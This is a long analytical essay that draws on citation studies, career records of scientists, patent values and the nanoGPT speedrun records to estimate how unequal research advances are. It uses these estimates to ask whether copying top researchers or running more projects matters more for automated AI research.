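When citation data are pooled across fields, some of the inequality comes from differences between the fields' averages. Developmental biology papers from 1999 averaged 39 citations, while aerospace engineering papers from that year averaged fewer than 6.

Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, removed this effect by dividing each paper's citation count, c, by the average for its field and year, c₀. An aerospace paper with 20 citations then scores 3.5, while a developmental biology paper with 100 scores 2.6. When they did this for 14 disciplines, the curves of their citation distributions nearly merged into one.

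The common citation curve is close to a lognormal with a sigma² of 1.3, or a sigma of 1.14. A paper's score is its citations divided by its field's average, so the mean score is always 1 and sigma is the only number left to fit. On this curve, the median paper receives about half of its field's average, and the top 1% of papers hold about 12% of citations. Fitted separately, disciplines ranged from a sigma² of 1.0 in microbiology to 1.8 in anaesthesiology. Radicchi and colleagues checked papers from 1990, 1999 and 2004 in three disciplines and found that they followed the same curve. They also found a common curve for the number of papers per author. The economist Robin Hanson has used the citation curve to argue about the lumpiness of progress, meaning how much of it comes from a few large advances.

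They also tested whether rescaling citation counts makes fields comparable. If it does, each discipline should have about 20% of its papers in the top 20% overall. The standard deviation of these shares across disciplines was 12.4 percentage points with raw counts and 1.15 with rescaled counts, close to the 1.09 that chance alone would produce.

The common curve can account for most of the concentration in Redner's data without a power law. If field averages vary as much as they did among the 14 disciplines, pooling fields raises the top 1% of papers' share of citations from 12% to about 15%. Adding uncited papers until they make up 47% of the total raises that share to more than 20%, close to the 23% that Redner's ranking implies.

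Later work limited the claim that one curve fits every field. *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) examined about 750,000 articles from 1999 in 184 fields. If the curve were universal, about 10% of each field's papers would be in the top 10% overall. The share was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, while chance would produce about 13 such fields. The share ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the branch of materials science that studies paper and wood. Most fields with high or low shares in 1999 also had them in 1994, so the differences were not just noise.

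Much of the disagreement came from uncited papers, which Radicchi and colleagues had left out. When Waltman and colleagues also left them out, only 23 of 176 fields fell outside the 9–11% range, compared with an expected 14. A single lognormal can underestimate the share of uncited papers. With an average of ten citations and a sigma² of 1.3, it leaves only about 2% of papers uncited, according to a calculation in *Universality of Performance Indicators based on Citation and Reference Counts* (2011). For aerospace engineering, where Waltman and colleagues found an average of two citations, the same calculation gives 26%, but the actual share was about two-thirds.

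The common curve also understates the number of very highly cited papers. Golosovsky and Solomon studied 418,438 physics papers, which had an average of 24 citations. If these papers followed the common curve, about 25 would have more than 1,000 citations, or about 45 after allowing for a twofold difference in average citations between branches of physics. The actual number was 190. The common curve therefore describes most papers in most fields well, but not the few that matter most in a search for the best idea.

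The table shows how much the choice of curve would matter if an idea's value were its citation count. As before, the field starts with 1,000 draws and keeps only the best.

| Fitted distribution | Rise in the best with 10,000 draws | Rise in the best with 1 million draws |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, alpha 1.7 (Redner, direct fits) | 3.9 times | 58 times |
| Power law, alpha 2.15 (Golosovsky and Solomon) | 2.9 times | 25 times |
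| Lognormal, sigma 1.42 (*Physical Review* papers, fit by Golosovsky and Solomon) | 2.4 times | 11 times |
| Lognormal, sigma 1.14 (Radicchi and colleagues) | 2.0 times | 6.7 times |

The fits differ by a factor of about two for a tenfold increase in draws and almost nine for a thousandfold increase.

### How equal papers could receive unequal citations

*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), a test of how well language models judge scientific papers, warns that a good fit to a citation curve is not evidence for any particular mechanism. For example, cumulative advantage can produce a power law even if all papers are equally good.

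Price set it out in 1976 in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, where an uncited paper suffers no penalty beyond missing the advantage that cited papers have. A simplified version, which ignores chance, shows how a power law results:

1. Suppose the literature contains t papers, and each new paper cites m earlier ones. A paper with k citations attracts new ones in proportion to k + w, where w is a head start that lets uncited papers receive their first citation.
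2. Added up over all papers, k + w comes to (m + w)t. Each new paper therefore brings a paper with k citations an average of m(k + w)/((m + w)t) more.
3. Solving this equation for the paper that was number s to appear gives k + w = w · (t/s)^(m/(m + w)). Earlier papers have more citations.
4. The share of papers with more than x citations is the share that appeared early enough, so P(X > x) = (w/(x + w))^(1 + w/m).

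For large x, this is a power law with alpha = 1 + w/m. If the head start equals the number of references per paper, alpha is 2, close to the measured values.

Highly cited papers can attract more citations even if authors don't know how many citations each paper has. *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review*, Redner's later study, describes an author who picks a paper at random and then cites either that paper or one from its reference list. A paper that appears in twice as many reference lists is twice as likely to be cited through this copying. If a fraction r of references are copied from another paper's list, the tail exponent alpha is 1/r, so copying half of them gives an alpha of 2.

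Misprints show that authors copy references. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, examined misprinted citations to twelve well-known papers and found that the great majority repeated misprints from earlier articles. One wrong page number appeared 78 times. They argue that copying can explain why some papers become highly cited. However, an author who copies a reference may still have read the paper, and it is unclear from misprints whether copying changes which papers authors cite or only how they type the details.

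An experiment can separate popularity from quality more cleanly. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 participants could download songs they had never heard. Only some could see what earlier participants had chosen. The researchers used the choices of the others as a measure of the songs' quality.

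Social influence made songs' success more unequal, and stronger influence increased the inequality. It also made success harder to predict, because the same song could do well in one group of participants and badly in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

The experiment shows that social influence can widen inequality among products whose quality hasn't changed, but not how much of the inequality in citations arises this way. Scientists have more reason to judge independently than listeners choosing a free song, because building on a wrong paper may waste months, while a bad song wastes only a few minutes.

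### Lasting differences between papers

Price's process does not easily explain why papers of the same age differ in citation counts. In the derivation above, the most cited papers are the oldest, but Redner's papers all appeared in 1981.

Chance can still separate papers of the same age, but not by enough to explain the most cited ones. If papers start equal and gain citations in proportion to k + w, where k is the citations they already have and w is a head start, their counts follow a negative binomial distribution, which is thin-tailed. Golosovsky and Solomon measured a head start of 1.1 in physics. With that value and an average of 24 citations, fewer than one paper in a billion billion would pass 1,000 citations, but about one in 2,200 did in their data.

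Citation rates in physics were proportional to k + w raised to a power between 1.2 and 1.28, so they rose slightly faster than k + w itself. This widens the gaps between papers' citation counts. Golosovsky and Solomon regard it as the main source of the power law, but they concluded that it was too weak to produce the runaways.

They also tracked individually the 89 physics papers from 1984 that had 30 or 31 citations by the end of 1986. If papers gained citations only in proportion to those they already had, the standard deviation of the 89 final counts would be about 18% of the average. The actual counts by 2008 ranged from 40 to 2,254. The most cited paper introduced a method for calculating the properties of metals that later researchers could use.

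Citation rates also persisted from year to year. Among papers of the same age with the same number of total citations, above 1,000, the correlation between one year's new citations and the next year's was more than 0.9. Something other than total citations kept some of these papers ahead of others.

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, include such differences in their model as a *fitness* for each paper, alongside cumulative advantage and a gradual loss of interest as papers age. If λ is a paper's fitness and a(t) is an ageing curve with a total area of 1, the paper gains citations at the rate λ · (k + m) · a(t), where m is a constant that gives new papers their head start. Dividing by k + m and adding up over the paper's lifetime gives ln((k + m)/m) = λ, so its final count is

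k = m · (e^λ − 1)

If m is 30, a paper with a fitness of 2 ends up with about 190 citations, and one with a fitness of 4 ends up with about 1,600. The second paper gets more than eight times as many because a fitter paper gains citations faster, and each citation helps attract more.

This model only partly counters the idea that heavy tails come from cumulative advantage. It attributes how papers rank by citations to lasting differences in fitness, meaning whatever makes papers attractive to cite, but those differences can be modest. If fitness follows a normal distribution, which is thin-tailed, citations are still heavy-tailed, with a roughly lognormal distribution.

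Researchers estimate a paper's fitness from its citations, so fitness is not an independent measure of quality. It includes anything that keeps citations coming, such as a famous author or a fashionable topic. It also does not make success easy to predict. Wang and colleagues found that early citations predict later ones for most papers, but not for the discoveries that end up with the most citations.

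Guo and Suo (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"*, claim that the mathematical derivation in the paper's supplement contains an error and, as written, leaves every paper with zero citations in the end. Their objection doesn't affect the evidence from the 89 physics papers, which doesn't depend on this model.

### From citations to the quality of ideas

To use a citation exponent in a model of research, a forecaster has to assume how a paper's citations relate to its value. If citations are proportional to value raised to a power b, the exponent for value is b times the exponent for citations.

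Cumulative advantage turns a small lead in quality into a larger lead in citations, which is a reason to expect b to be above 1. If b is 2, an alpha of 2.15 for citations means an alpha of 4.3 for value, and ten times as many draws make the best idea 1.7 times as valuable instead of 2.9 times.

But b could also be below 1. Golosovsky and Solomon note that very important papers eventually become common knowledge, and authors stop citing them. A result that transforms a field may also be worth far more than 100 times as much as a useful paper with 1% of its citations. If b is 0.5, alpha for value is 1.08, and ten times as many draws make the best idea 8.5 times as good. Citation records can't determine b, because they contain no separate measure of value.

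Luck also affects citations, so papers may differ less in quality than in citations. If half of the variance in the logarithm of citations within a field is unrelated to quality, the sigma for quality is 0.81 instead of 1.14, and the top 1% of papers hold about 6% of the value instead of 12%. The music experiment and the copied misprints make some adjustment for luck reasonable, but neither shows how large it should be.

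Citation data are more useful for comparisons that don't require converting citations to value, such as whether a field's papers are more unequal in one period than in another. Comparisons between fields are still open to interpretation. Waltman and colleagues suggest that citations may be more unequal in some fields because the papers there really differ more in influence. Radicchi and colleagues warn that a paper with an outstanding score in a narrow speciality may matter less to science than one with a lower score in a field with wider uses.

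The same problem arises when AI systems learn to choose research topics from citation records. In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) trained a neural network to predict which pairs of scientific concepts not yet studied together would attract many citations within three years. They measured impact by citations "for lack of better metrics". In most tests, the network ranked a randomly chosen high-impact pair above a randomly chosen pair from the rest more than 90% of the time.

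Much of that success came from predicting which pairs anyone would study at all. When Gu and Krenn considered only pairs that researchers went on to connect, the network ranked a pair with at least 100 citations above one with five or fewer about 67% of the time on later data. Its highest-ranked pair among all those nobody had studied by January 2023 was "renewable energy" and "cancer cell", which Gu and Krenn describe as a very high-risk bet.

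## How unequal scientists are, from career records

Researchers group papers by author and follow whole careers to learn whether the best papers come from exceptional scientists or from ordinary ones whose projects happened to succeed. Citation records for single papers don't show this. The answer matters for automated research because many copies of an AI system that matches the best scientists could outperform a field of typical researchers if scientists differ greatly in how good their papers are. If success depends mostly on the luck of single projects, trying many projects matters more.

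### How many papers each scientist writes

Lotka (1926), in *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, counted each author's entries in the 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts* for surnames beginning with A or B. Of 6,891 chemists, 3,991 had one entry, 1,059 had two and 493 had three. He concluded that the number of authors with n papers is about 1/n² of the number with one paper, a pattern now known as Lotka's law. For every 100 chemists with one paper, it predicts 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

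Grouping his data by doublings shows what the law means for the total.

| Entries per chemist | Chemists | Share of chemists | Share of all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,991 | 58% | 17% |
| 2–3 | 1,552 | 23% | 16% |
| 4–7 | 715 | 10% | 16% |
| 8–15 | 383 | 6% | 18% |
| 16–31 | 182 | 3% | 17% |
| 32 or more | 68 | 1% | 16% |

Each row has about half as many chemists as the row above, but they are about twice as productive, so every row contributes a similar number of papers. The most productive 1% wrote nearly as many papers as the 58% who appeared once.

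Lotka's exponent of 2 describes the density, so the tail exponent alpha is 1, and a Pareto distribution with that tail exponent has no finite mean. The law must therefore stop holding at some point. In these data it stops at around 32 papers, where the last row covers several doublings but contributes no more than the others.

That breakdown also explains why a better-known rule fails. In 1963, Price proposed that half of a field's papers come from the square root of its number of authors. Lotka counted 6,891 chemists, so the 83 most productive should have written half the papers. They wrote 18%, and it took about 600 chemists to reach half. Price's rule would follow from Lotka's law if the law held even for the most productive authors, but the top chemist would then have written about 4,000 papers in ten years. The actual maximum was 346, and the next highest was 114. Later studies in several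 disciplines also contradicted Price's rule.

Counting papers gives trivial ones the same weight as great ones, so Lotka also used a history of physics up to 1900 that listed only outstanding contributions. The exponent was again close to 2, and the top 1% of the 1,325 physicists listed had made 11% of the contributions. So the inequality doesn't come only from people who publish many minor papers.

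### Skills that multiply

The physicist William Shockley reported in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) that some people publish at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ much less in how fast they run a mile or speak.

His explanation, that publishing depends on the product of about eight abilities, implies that publication rates are roughly lognormal. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and a sum of many independent terms is roughly normal. Suppose someone one standard deviation above the median in one ability is 42% better at it than the median scientist, which is a sigma of 0.35. Eight independent abilities then give a sigma of 0.35 × √8, or about 1. If people who are good at one tend to be good at the others, sigma is larger.

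The essay *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers* treats each step as a hurdle that a researcher clears with some probability. Someone who nearly always fails at one hurdle publishes little, however good they are at the rest. This version of the model also limits the gain from automating a single step. If half of a researcher's projects fail because the results are never written up, an AI system that always writes them up only doubles the researcher's output.

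According to the essay, Shockley also observed that the best researchers earn perhaps 50% to 100% more than average but produce at least ten times as much, and he concluded that a laboratory gets the most for its money by hiring them. The same reasoning favours copying the best researcher, if the copies cost no more than copies of anyone else.

The data do not establish how many abilities there are or which ones matter. Zener (1970) fit Shockley's data very well with just three factors, which he interpreted as curiosity, intellectual tools and drive. He added that Shockley's samples were too small to distinguish this model decisively from a Pareto or lognormal distribution.

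### A personal factor times a random draw

Separating the effect of the scientist from that of the project requires a measure of each paper's quality. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) measured this by the citations a paper received in its first ten years. Its main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and at least one every five years. It also covered 24,630 scientists in six other disciplines.

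A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first they published, the last or any in between. Physicists did tend to publish it in the first 20 years of their careers, but only because of how many papers they wrote at each stage. Researchers showed this by shuffling the citation counts among each scientist's papers while keeping the publication dates. After shuffling, the timing of top papers was indistinguishable from the real timing. Average citations also did not rise before the top paper or stay higher after it.

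Independent draws from a fixed distribution would produce this pattern, but that distribution could differ between scientists. Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which every paper by every physicist came from the same distribution, so that physicists differed only in how many papers they wrote. The model did not reproduce how steeply citations to a physicist's best paper rose with the number of papers, or explain why some physicists' papers consistently did better than those of equally productive colleagues.

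They therefore gave each scientist a personal factor, Q, which stays constant throughout a career. A paper's citations are

c = Q · p

where p is a random draw from a distribution that is the same for everyone. Both Q and p are lognormal. In the fitted model, the variance of log p is 0.93 and the variance of log Q is 0.21, and the two are independent. The author's identity therefore accounts for 0.21/(0.21 + 0.93), or 18%, of the variance in the logarithm of a single paper's citations. A physicist at the 99th percentile of Q gets 2.9 times as many citations per paper as the median physicist, whereas a paper at the 99th percentile of p gets 9.4 times as many as the median paper by the same person.

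The other 82% is luck only in the sense that it varies from one paper to the next. It includes how promising each project was, which a good judge might have partly seen beforehand.

Differences between scientists become easier to see as papers accumulate, because luck averages out. With the fitted variances, these differences account for 53% of the variance in physicists' average log citations after five papers and 82% after 20. A high citation average over a long record is therefore good evidence of a high Q, but a single success is weak evidence.

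Writing more papers raises the expected citations of every scientist's most-cited paper by about the same percentage. According to Sinatra and colleagues, a physicist with a Q of 1.2 who writes 100 papers can expect the best one to get about 30 citations, compared with 250 for a physicist with a Q of 10. Doubling the number of papers adds about 7 citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's, an increase of a fifth or slightly more for both. In *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019), Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra applied the model to careers outside science and got results consistent with those for scientists.

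### Hot streaks

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, found that a scientist's best papers cluster more than they would if Q were constant and every draw independent. Among 20,040 scientists, each of the three most cited papers was, on its own, equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence. But the top two were next to each other 1.57 times as often as in shuffled careers. In a career of 50 papers, this raises the chance that they are adjacent from 4% to about 6%.

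Liu and colleagues explained the pattern with a model in which a scientist's typical log citations rise to a higher level for a while and then fall back. In the fitted model, 90% of scientists had at least one such hot streak, and about two-thirds of those had only one. Streaks most often lasted about 3.7 years and began at a random point in the career, which is why the timing of any single hit looks random. Scientists did not publish more papers during a streak.

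The 90% figure depends on a model built to detect streaks, and a career with large random swings can appear to contain one. The comparison with shuffled careers is stronger evidence because it does not require assuming that streaks exist.

Liu and colleagues mention one possible cause of a streak, which is that a scientist may find a groundbreaking idea and get several papers from it. The papers in a streak would then not be independent draws, and a career of 50 papers would contain fewer than 50 separate ideas. A laboratory that noticed the first success could benefit by moving effort into the same line of work. Scientists don't seem to do this much, since their output stays the same during a streak.

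### Who is in the sample

In the fields where Daniel and Todd found heavy tails, the top 1% account for anywhere from 4% of the total (papers by the long-career physicists) to more than 80% (the value of start-up companies). For simpler jobs such as cooking or delivering mail, they report that the top 1% account for only 3% to 3.7%.

How unequal scientists appear depends as much on who is counted as on what is measured. The top 1% wrote 4% of the papers in the sample of long-career physicists but 16% in Lotka's. Field and period may explain some of the difference, but Lotka counted everyone who published at least once in ten years, while Sinatra and colleagues kept only people who had published steadily for at least two decades. The main physics sample therefore excludes people who left research early, who may have had lower values of Q. If so, the 18% figure understates how much people differ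 among everyone who tries research.

### What the personal factor measures

Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as a scientist's ability to improve on a project's potential, but they calculate it from citations, so using it to forecast citations is partly circular. In one test, they estimated Q from a scientist's first 20 papers and predicted the h-index after 40. (A scientist has an h-index of 15 if 15 of their papers have at least 15 citations each.) The actual value was within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71% of scientists, compared with about 95% expected from a well-calibrated model with normal errors. The model fell short even though half of the 40 papers had already been used to estimate Q.

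The researchers avoided the overlap by estimating Q separately from the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists, each with at least 50 papers. In 95% of cases, the two values differed by no more than chance would allow. This is good evidence that differences in citation rates persist, but something other than ability could cause them.

Reputation is one possible explanation for the inequality. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, simulated 1,000 scientists of equal talent who each publish 25 papers. The first citations are random, but after that authors mostly copy citations from earlier work, and the chance of copying a citation rises with the logarithm of the number of citations the cited scientist already has. Another 10% of citations are self-citations, which Simkin added to bring the results closer to the real data. In more than half of the simulations,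 at least one scientist wrote three or more of the 25 most cited papers. Without the reputation effect, the chance of this would be about 0.2%. Simkin also argues that Sinatra and colleagues miscalculated one of the curves for the model without Q. The corrected curve is much closer to the Q-model's, though the Q-model still fits better.

The simulation shows only that reputation could produce persistent differences between equally able scientists. If reputation were the main cause, papers published after a scientist's most famous one should do better than those before it, but Sinatra and colleagues found no such difference. Their test could miss some of the difference because citations are counted over ten years, so a famous paper can also draw attention to work published shortly before it. The test also doesn't rule out advantages that a scientist has from the start, such as a post at a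 prestigious university.

Prizes offer a check that does not rely on citations alone. Ranking physicists by Q picked out Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations or number of papers. Prizes and citations agree less in mathematics. Simkin found only 6 of the 22 Abel Prize winners on a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists. But fewer than 1% of mathematicians are on that list, so the winners are still much more likely to be on it than other mathematicians.

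The way credit for joint papers is assigned affects some of the evidence more than the rest. Lotka assigned every joint paper to its senior author, and suggested treating Abderhalden, the chemist with 346 entries, separately because he had help producing them. When Sinatra and colleagues divided the credit among co-authors, their model still fitted the data with slightly different parameters. Leaving out any one collaborator also had little effect on a scientist's Q.

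These checks do not control for the advantages of a large or well-funded laboratory, which last even as its members change. Early success may also attract money that funds later success. Sinatra and colleagues had no data on grants, and they say that the effects of education, institution and the size of the research community on Q remain unknown. Their equations would be the same if Q reflected such factors instead of ability.

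### Copying the best researcher or trying more ideas

The fitted variances allow a rough comparison of the two strategies. Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers, each by a different researcher, and citations measure value. The field could publish ten times as many papers by similar researchers, or replace every researcher with a copy of one at the 99th percentile of Q.

| Change | Total value | Value of the best paper |
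|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many papers | 10 times | 2.0 times |
| Every researcher at the 99th percentile | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| The same, if half the variance in log Q comes from surroundings | 2.0 times | 1.8 times |
| Ten times as many papers, all by researchers at the 99th percentile | 26 times | 3.9 times |

Ten times as many papers are worth far more than better researchers if the values of papers add up, but the two changes have nearly the same effect if only the best paper counts. This holds even though differences between authors explain only 18% of the variance in a single paper's success. A high Q raises the value of every paper, including the luckiest one, while extra papers, as draws from a lognormal distribution, improve the best result only slowly.

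The third row of the table assumes that half of the variance in log Q comes from things like funding, equipment and reputation, which an AI system would not acquire by imitating how a researcher thinks. The true share could be higher or lower. The model assumes that all scientists draw their projects from the same distribution, so a scientist who regularly chooses better problems has a higher Q. We therefore can't tell from the estimates how much of Q is research taste, which some AI forecasts treat as a separate quantity.

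The last row also assumes 10,000 independent draws. If copies of one researcher proposed only 1,000 distinct ideas between them, the best paper would be about 2.1 times as valuable as before, not 3.9 times.

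## How unequal single advances are, in money and performance

Citation records can't show how much more one advance is worth than another. Economists have estimated the monetary value of patents by surveying owners, adding up licence income and tracking share prices. In machine learning, a public competition shows how much each advance sped up the same task. In all these data, a few advances account for a large share of the total value or speedup, though the size of that share depends heavily on what counts as one advance.

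### What patents are worth

*Exploring the tail of patented invention value distributions* (Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel, 2003) studied German patents from 1977 that their owners had renewed for the full legal term. The researchers asked the owners for the lowest price at which they would have sold each patent in 1980 if they had known how profitable it would be. A lognormal distribution best fitted the upper tail of the values they gave.

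*Technology policy for a world of skew-distributed outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) compared eight data sets on the returns to inventions from companies and universities. The top tenth of inventions brought in between 48% and 93% of the returns, depending on the data set. If the returns were lognormal, these shares would imply a sigma between 1.2 and 2.8. On the common citation curve, where sigma is 1.14, the top tenth of papers hold 44% of the citations. Going from 1,000 draws to 10,000 makes the best draw 2.0 times as good on the citation curve and 5.7 times as good at a sigma of 2.8.

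Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, looked for the point where a Pareto tail begins in data on patent citations, Dutch and British owners' estimates of their patents' value, and Harvard University's licence income. The distributions looked lognormal overall, but their tails were heavier. Silverberg and Verspagen used a statistical rule to choose the start of the tail for citations and licence income. They tried several starting points for the owners' estimates, because the owners had answered in broad bands. The tail exponent alpha was around 0.7 for the monetary measures and between 3 and 5 for citations.

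An alpha of 0.7 would mean that ten times as many draws make the best patent 27 times as valuable, and that the average value never converges. This estimate is a shaky basis for a forecast because it depends on a small number of very valuable patents, and owners had to guess what many of them were worth. The gap between money and citations is more useful. If citations are proportional to value raised to a power b, these exponents put b at roughly 0.2, so a patent worth 1,000 times as much as another would get only about four times as many citations. The money and citation figures come from different sets of patents, and patents cite each other for legal reasons that don't apply to papers. Still, this is some evidence that citations can greatly understate differences in value.

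*Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) used a much larger sample of nearly two million US patents granted to listed companies between 1926 and 2010. It estimated each patent's value from the change in the company's share price in the days after the grant. The average patent was worth about three times as much as the median one. If patent values were lognormal with that ratio, sigma would be about 1.5 and the top tenth of patents would hold about 60% of the value.

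Their method partly determines how unequal the patents look. To separate a patent's effect from ordinary movements in the share price, they had to assume a shape for the distribution of effects. They also divided the gain equally among patents granted to a company on the same day, which hides differences between them. But the same percentage rise in the share price is worth more at a larger company, so some of the inequality between patents reflects differences in company size.

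All these figures measure what a patent is worth to its owner, including the profit from keeping competitors out of a market. They leave out the benefit to everyone else and inventions that nobody patented. The German survey also leaves out patents that lapsed early, most of which were presumably worth little, so inequality among all German patents was probably greater than in the survey.

### Hanson's case that AI research is not unusually lumpy

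Hanson argued in 2018 that progress in AI is probably no lumpier than progress elsewhere. He was responding to people who expect one AI system to pull far ahead of all others. As he understood it, this expectation depends on progress coming in a few large advances, so that one team could gain a big lead by finding one of them.

Hanson had two main pieces of evidence. Research on innovation finds that most of the value usually comes from many small innovations, despite exceptions such as nuclear weapons. The common citation curve also suggests that citations are about equally unequal in every field. Hanson reasoned that a field with lumpier progress should have more unequal citations, so unusually lumpy progress in machine learning would show up in its citation record. He expected no such difference, but said that a clear exception in recent machine learning papers could change his mind.

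In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that the speed or energy efficiency of the best locomotive has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, with the biggest jumps making up a small fraction of the total rise. He suggested that big ideas usually need many small complementary ones before they work, which spreads out their effect.

The evidence on citations is weaker than Hanson suggested when he said in the interview that the most cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations. Even on the common curve, the top tenth of papers receive 44%. On curves fitted to single disciplines, they receive 39% in microbiology and 52% in anaesthesiology.

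Hanson pointed out that citations could fail to detect lumpiness if they depend on an advance's rank within its field and not on its size. Suppose the best advance in one field is worth 1,000 times the median and the best in another is worth three times the median. If authors in both fields cite the best paper most, the second-best a little less and so on, the two citation curves will look identical. Hanson thought this would be surprising and wanted clear evidence before believing it. The patent data make it more plausible, since they suggest that citations rise much more slowly than value. He also wrote that data on patent values would be more directly relevant, and asked whether those values were more unequal in computing and AI. Results that pool all technologies can't answer that question, but they suggest that the top tenth of inventions often account for more monetary value than all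 the others combined.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had debated Hanson about this a decade earlier, offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample and emphasised how quickly it had improved. DeepMind announced the program in 2017. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using the knowledge people had built up about the game, and became stronger than the earlier programs that had used it.

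Hanson replied that one large event shouldn't much change estimates of a distribution, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how often each size occurs. Two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence. In the interview, he accepted that AlphaGo was a lump but considered it in line with the previous 70 years of computing.

The strength of his reply depends on how firmly earlier evidence had established the distribution. An advance worth 50 times the average is about 20 times as likely under a Pareto with alpha 2 as under a lognormal with sigma 1. For someone unsure which is right, seeing one such advance would raise the odds of the Pareto by a factor of up to 20, and seeing two by up to 400. Seismologists already have a long record of earthquakes, so they learn little from one more. Nobody had a comparable record of AI advances, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky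 measured how much larger AlphaGo Zero was than a typical one. Yudkowsky's example is also weaker evidence because it was one of the most striking results in a large field, and every field has a most striking result, even if its advances are only modestly unequal.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, a competition, provides such a record for one small part of AI research. Contestants try to train a small language model, similar to the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has to predict text from a fixed data set to a fixed standard of accuracy. Each record-setting entry builds on the public code of the one before.

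METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, counted 77 training-time records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The first record was the starting point of 45 minutes, and the next 76 cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

A 10% cut in training time saved 4.5 minutes at the start of the competition but would save less than 9 seconds now. Logarithms put early and late records on the same scale. A record's share of the total gain is

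ln(old time / new time) / ln(45 / 1.43)

The table applies this to the times that Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, lists for the first 21 records.

| Record | Main change | New time (minutes) | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned learning rate and new way of encoding word positions | 31.4 | 10.4% |
| 3 | Muon optimiser | 24.9 | 6.7% |
| 4 | Improvements to Muon | 22.3 | 3.2% |
| 5 | Four changes to the model's design | 15.2 | 11.1% |
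| 6 | Muon's calculations divided among the chips | 13.1 | 4.3% |
| 7 | Newer version of the PyTorch software | 12.0 | 2.5% |
| 8 | Separate tables for input and output words | 10.8 | 3.1% |
| 9 | Shortcut connections and other changes | 8.2 | 8.0% |
| 10 | Lower-precision arithmetic | 7.8 | 1.5% |
| 11 | More shortcuts and a doubled learning rate | 7.2 | 2.3% |
| 12 | FlexAttention software and much longer passages of text | 5.03 | 10.4% |
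| 13 | Attention span that widens during training | 4.66 | 2.2% |
| 14 | Extra word tables for the attention layers | 4.41 | 1.6% |
| 15 | Rearranged word tables and faster code | 3.95 | 3.2% |
| 16 | Split word tables and attention changes | 3.80 | 1.1% |
| 17 | Fewer word tables and one fewer attention layer | 3.57 | 1.8% |
| 18 | Lower limit on output scores | 3.4 | 1.4% |
| 19 | 8-bit arithmetic in the output layer and other changes | 3.142 | 2.3% |
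| 20 | Several small changes to attention and Muon | 2.992 | 1.4% |
| 21 | Smaller batches of text | 2.933 | 0.6% |
| 22–77 | 56 further records | 1.43 | 20.8% together |

Muon, a new method for updating a model's parameters, cut training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. That was 6.7% of the total gain, about five times the average improvement's 1.3%. The five largest improvements account for 47% of the gain, and the eight largest, about a tenth of the 76, account for 57%. A lognormal distribution with a sigma of about 1.4 and a Pareto distribution with an alpha of about 1.3 would both produce similar shares, and 76 improvements are too few to distinguish them.

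The ledger has a small discontinuity at record 21. A later copy, on Trendshift's *AI prompts* page, shows that the organisers timed that record again under new rules and with newer software, which raised it from 2.933 to 3.014 minutes. Correcting for this changes the shares only slightly.

Most of the inequality is between early and late records. The first 20 improvements cut the time by an average of 13% each and produced 79% of the gain, while the next 56 cut it by an average of 1.3% each. Among the first 20, the largest quarter account for 59% of the gain, almost exactly the share expected from an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an account of progress in 2025, gives rough estimates for 16 later changes, ranging from half a second to four seconds each. The largest quarter of these account for half of the total, which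 is even less concentrated. Much of the apparent heavy tail in the full set of records therefore comes from pooling a period of large gains with a period of small ones. An AI system joining the competition today faces a distribution closer to that of the later period.

### What counts as one advance

Three of the five largest records combined several changes. Splitting the 11.1% for record 5 equally among its four changes would leave each with less than 3%. Records 4 and 6 refined Muon or reduced the compute it needs, so they could also reasonably be grouped with record 3. Together, the three account for 14% of the gain, more than any single record.

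A second speedrun, for a model about three times as large, shows how much progress bundling can put into a single record. The starting time was 5.8 hours, and the first new record, in January 2025, cut it to 29.3 minutes. The next six records brought it down only to 24.5 minutes, so that first record accounts for 93% of the logarithmic gain up to that point. Jordan set it by scaling up the methods that contestants had already developed for the smaller model, not through a single new idea. A company that secretly accumulates many small improvements and then releases them in one product would likewise appear to outsiders to have made a single huge advance.

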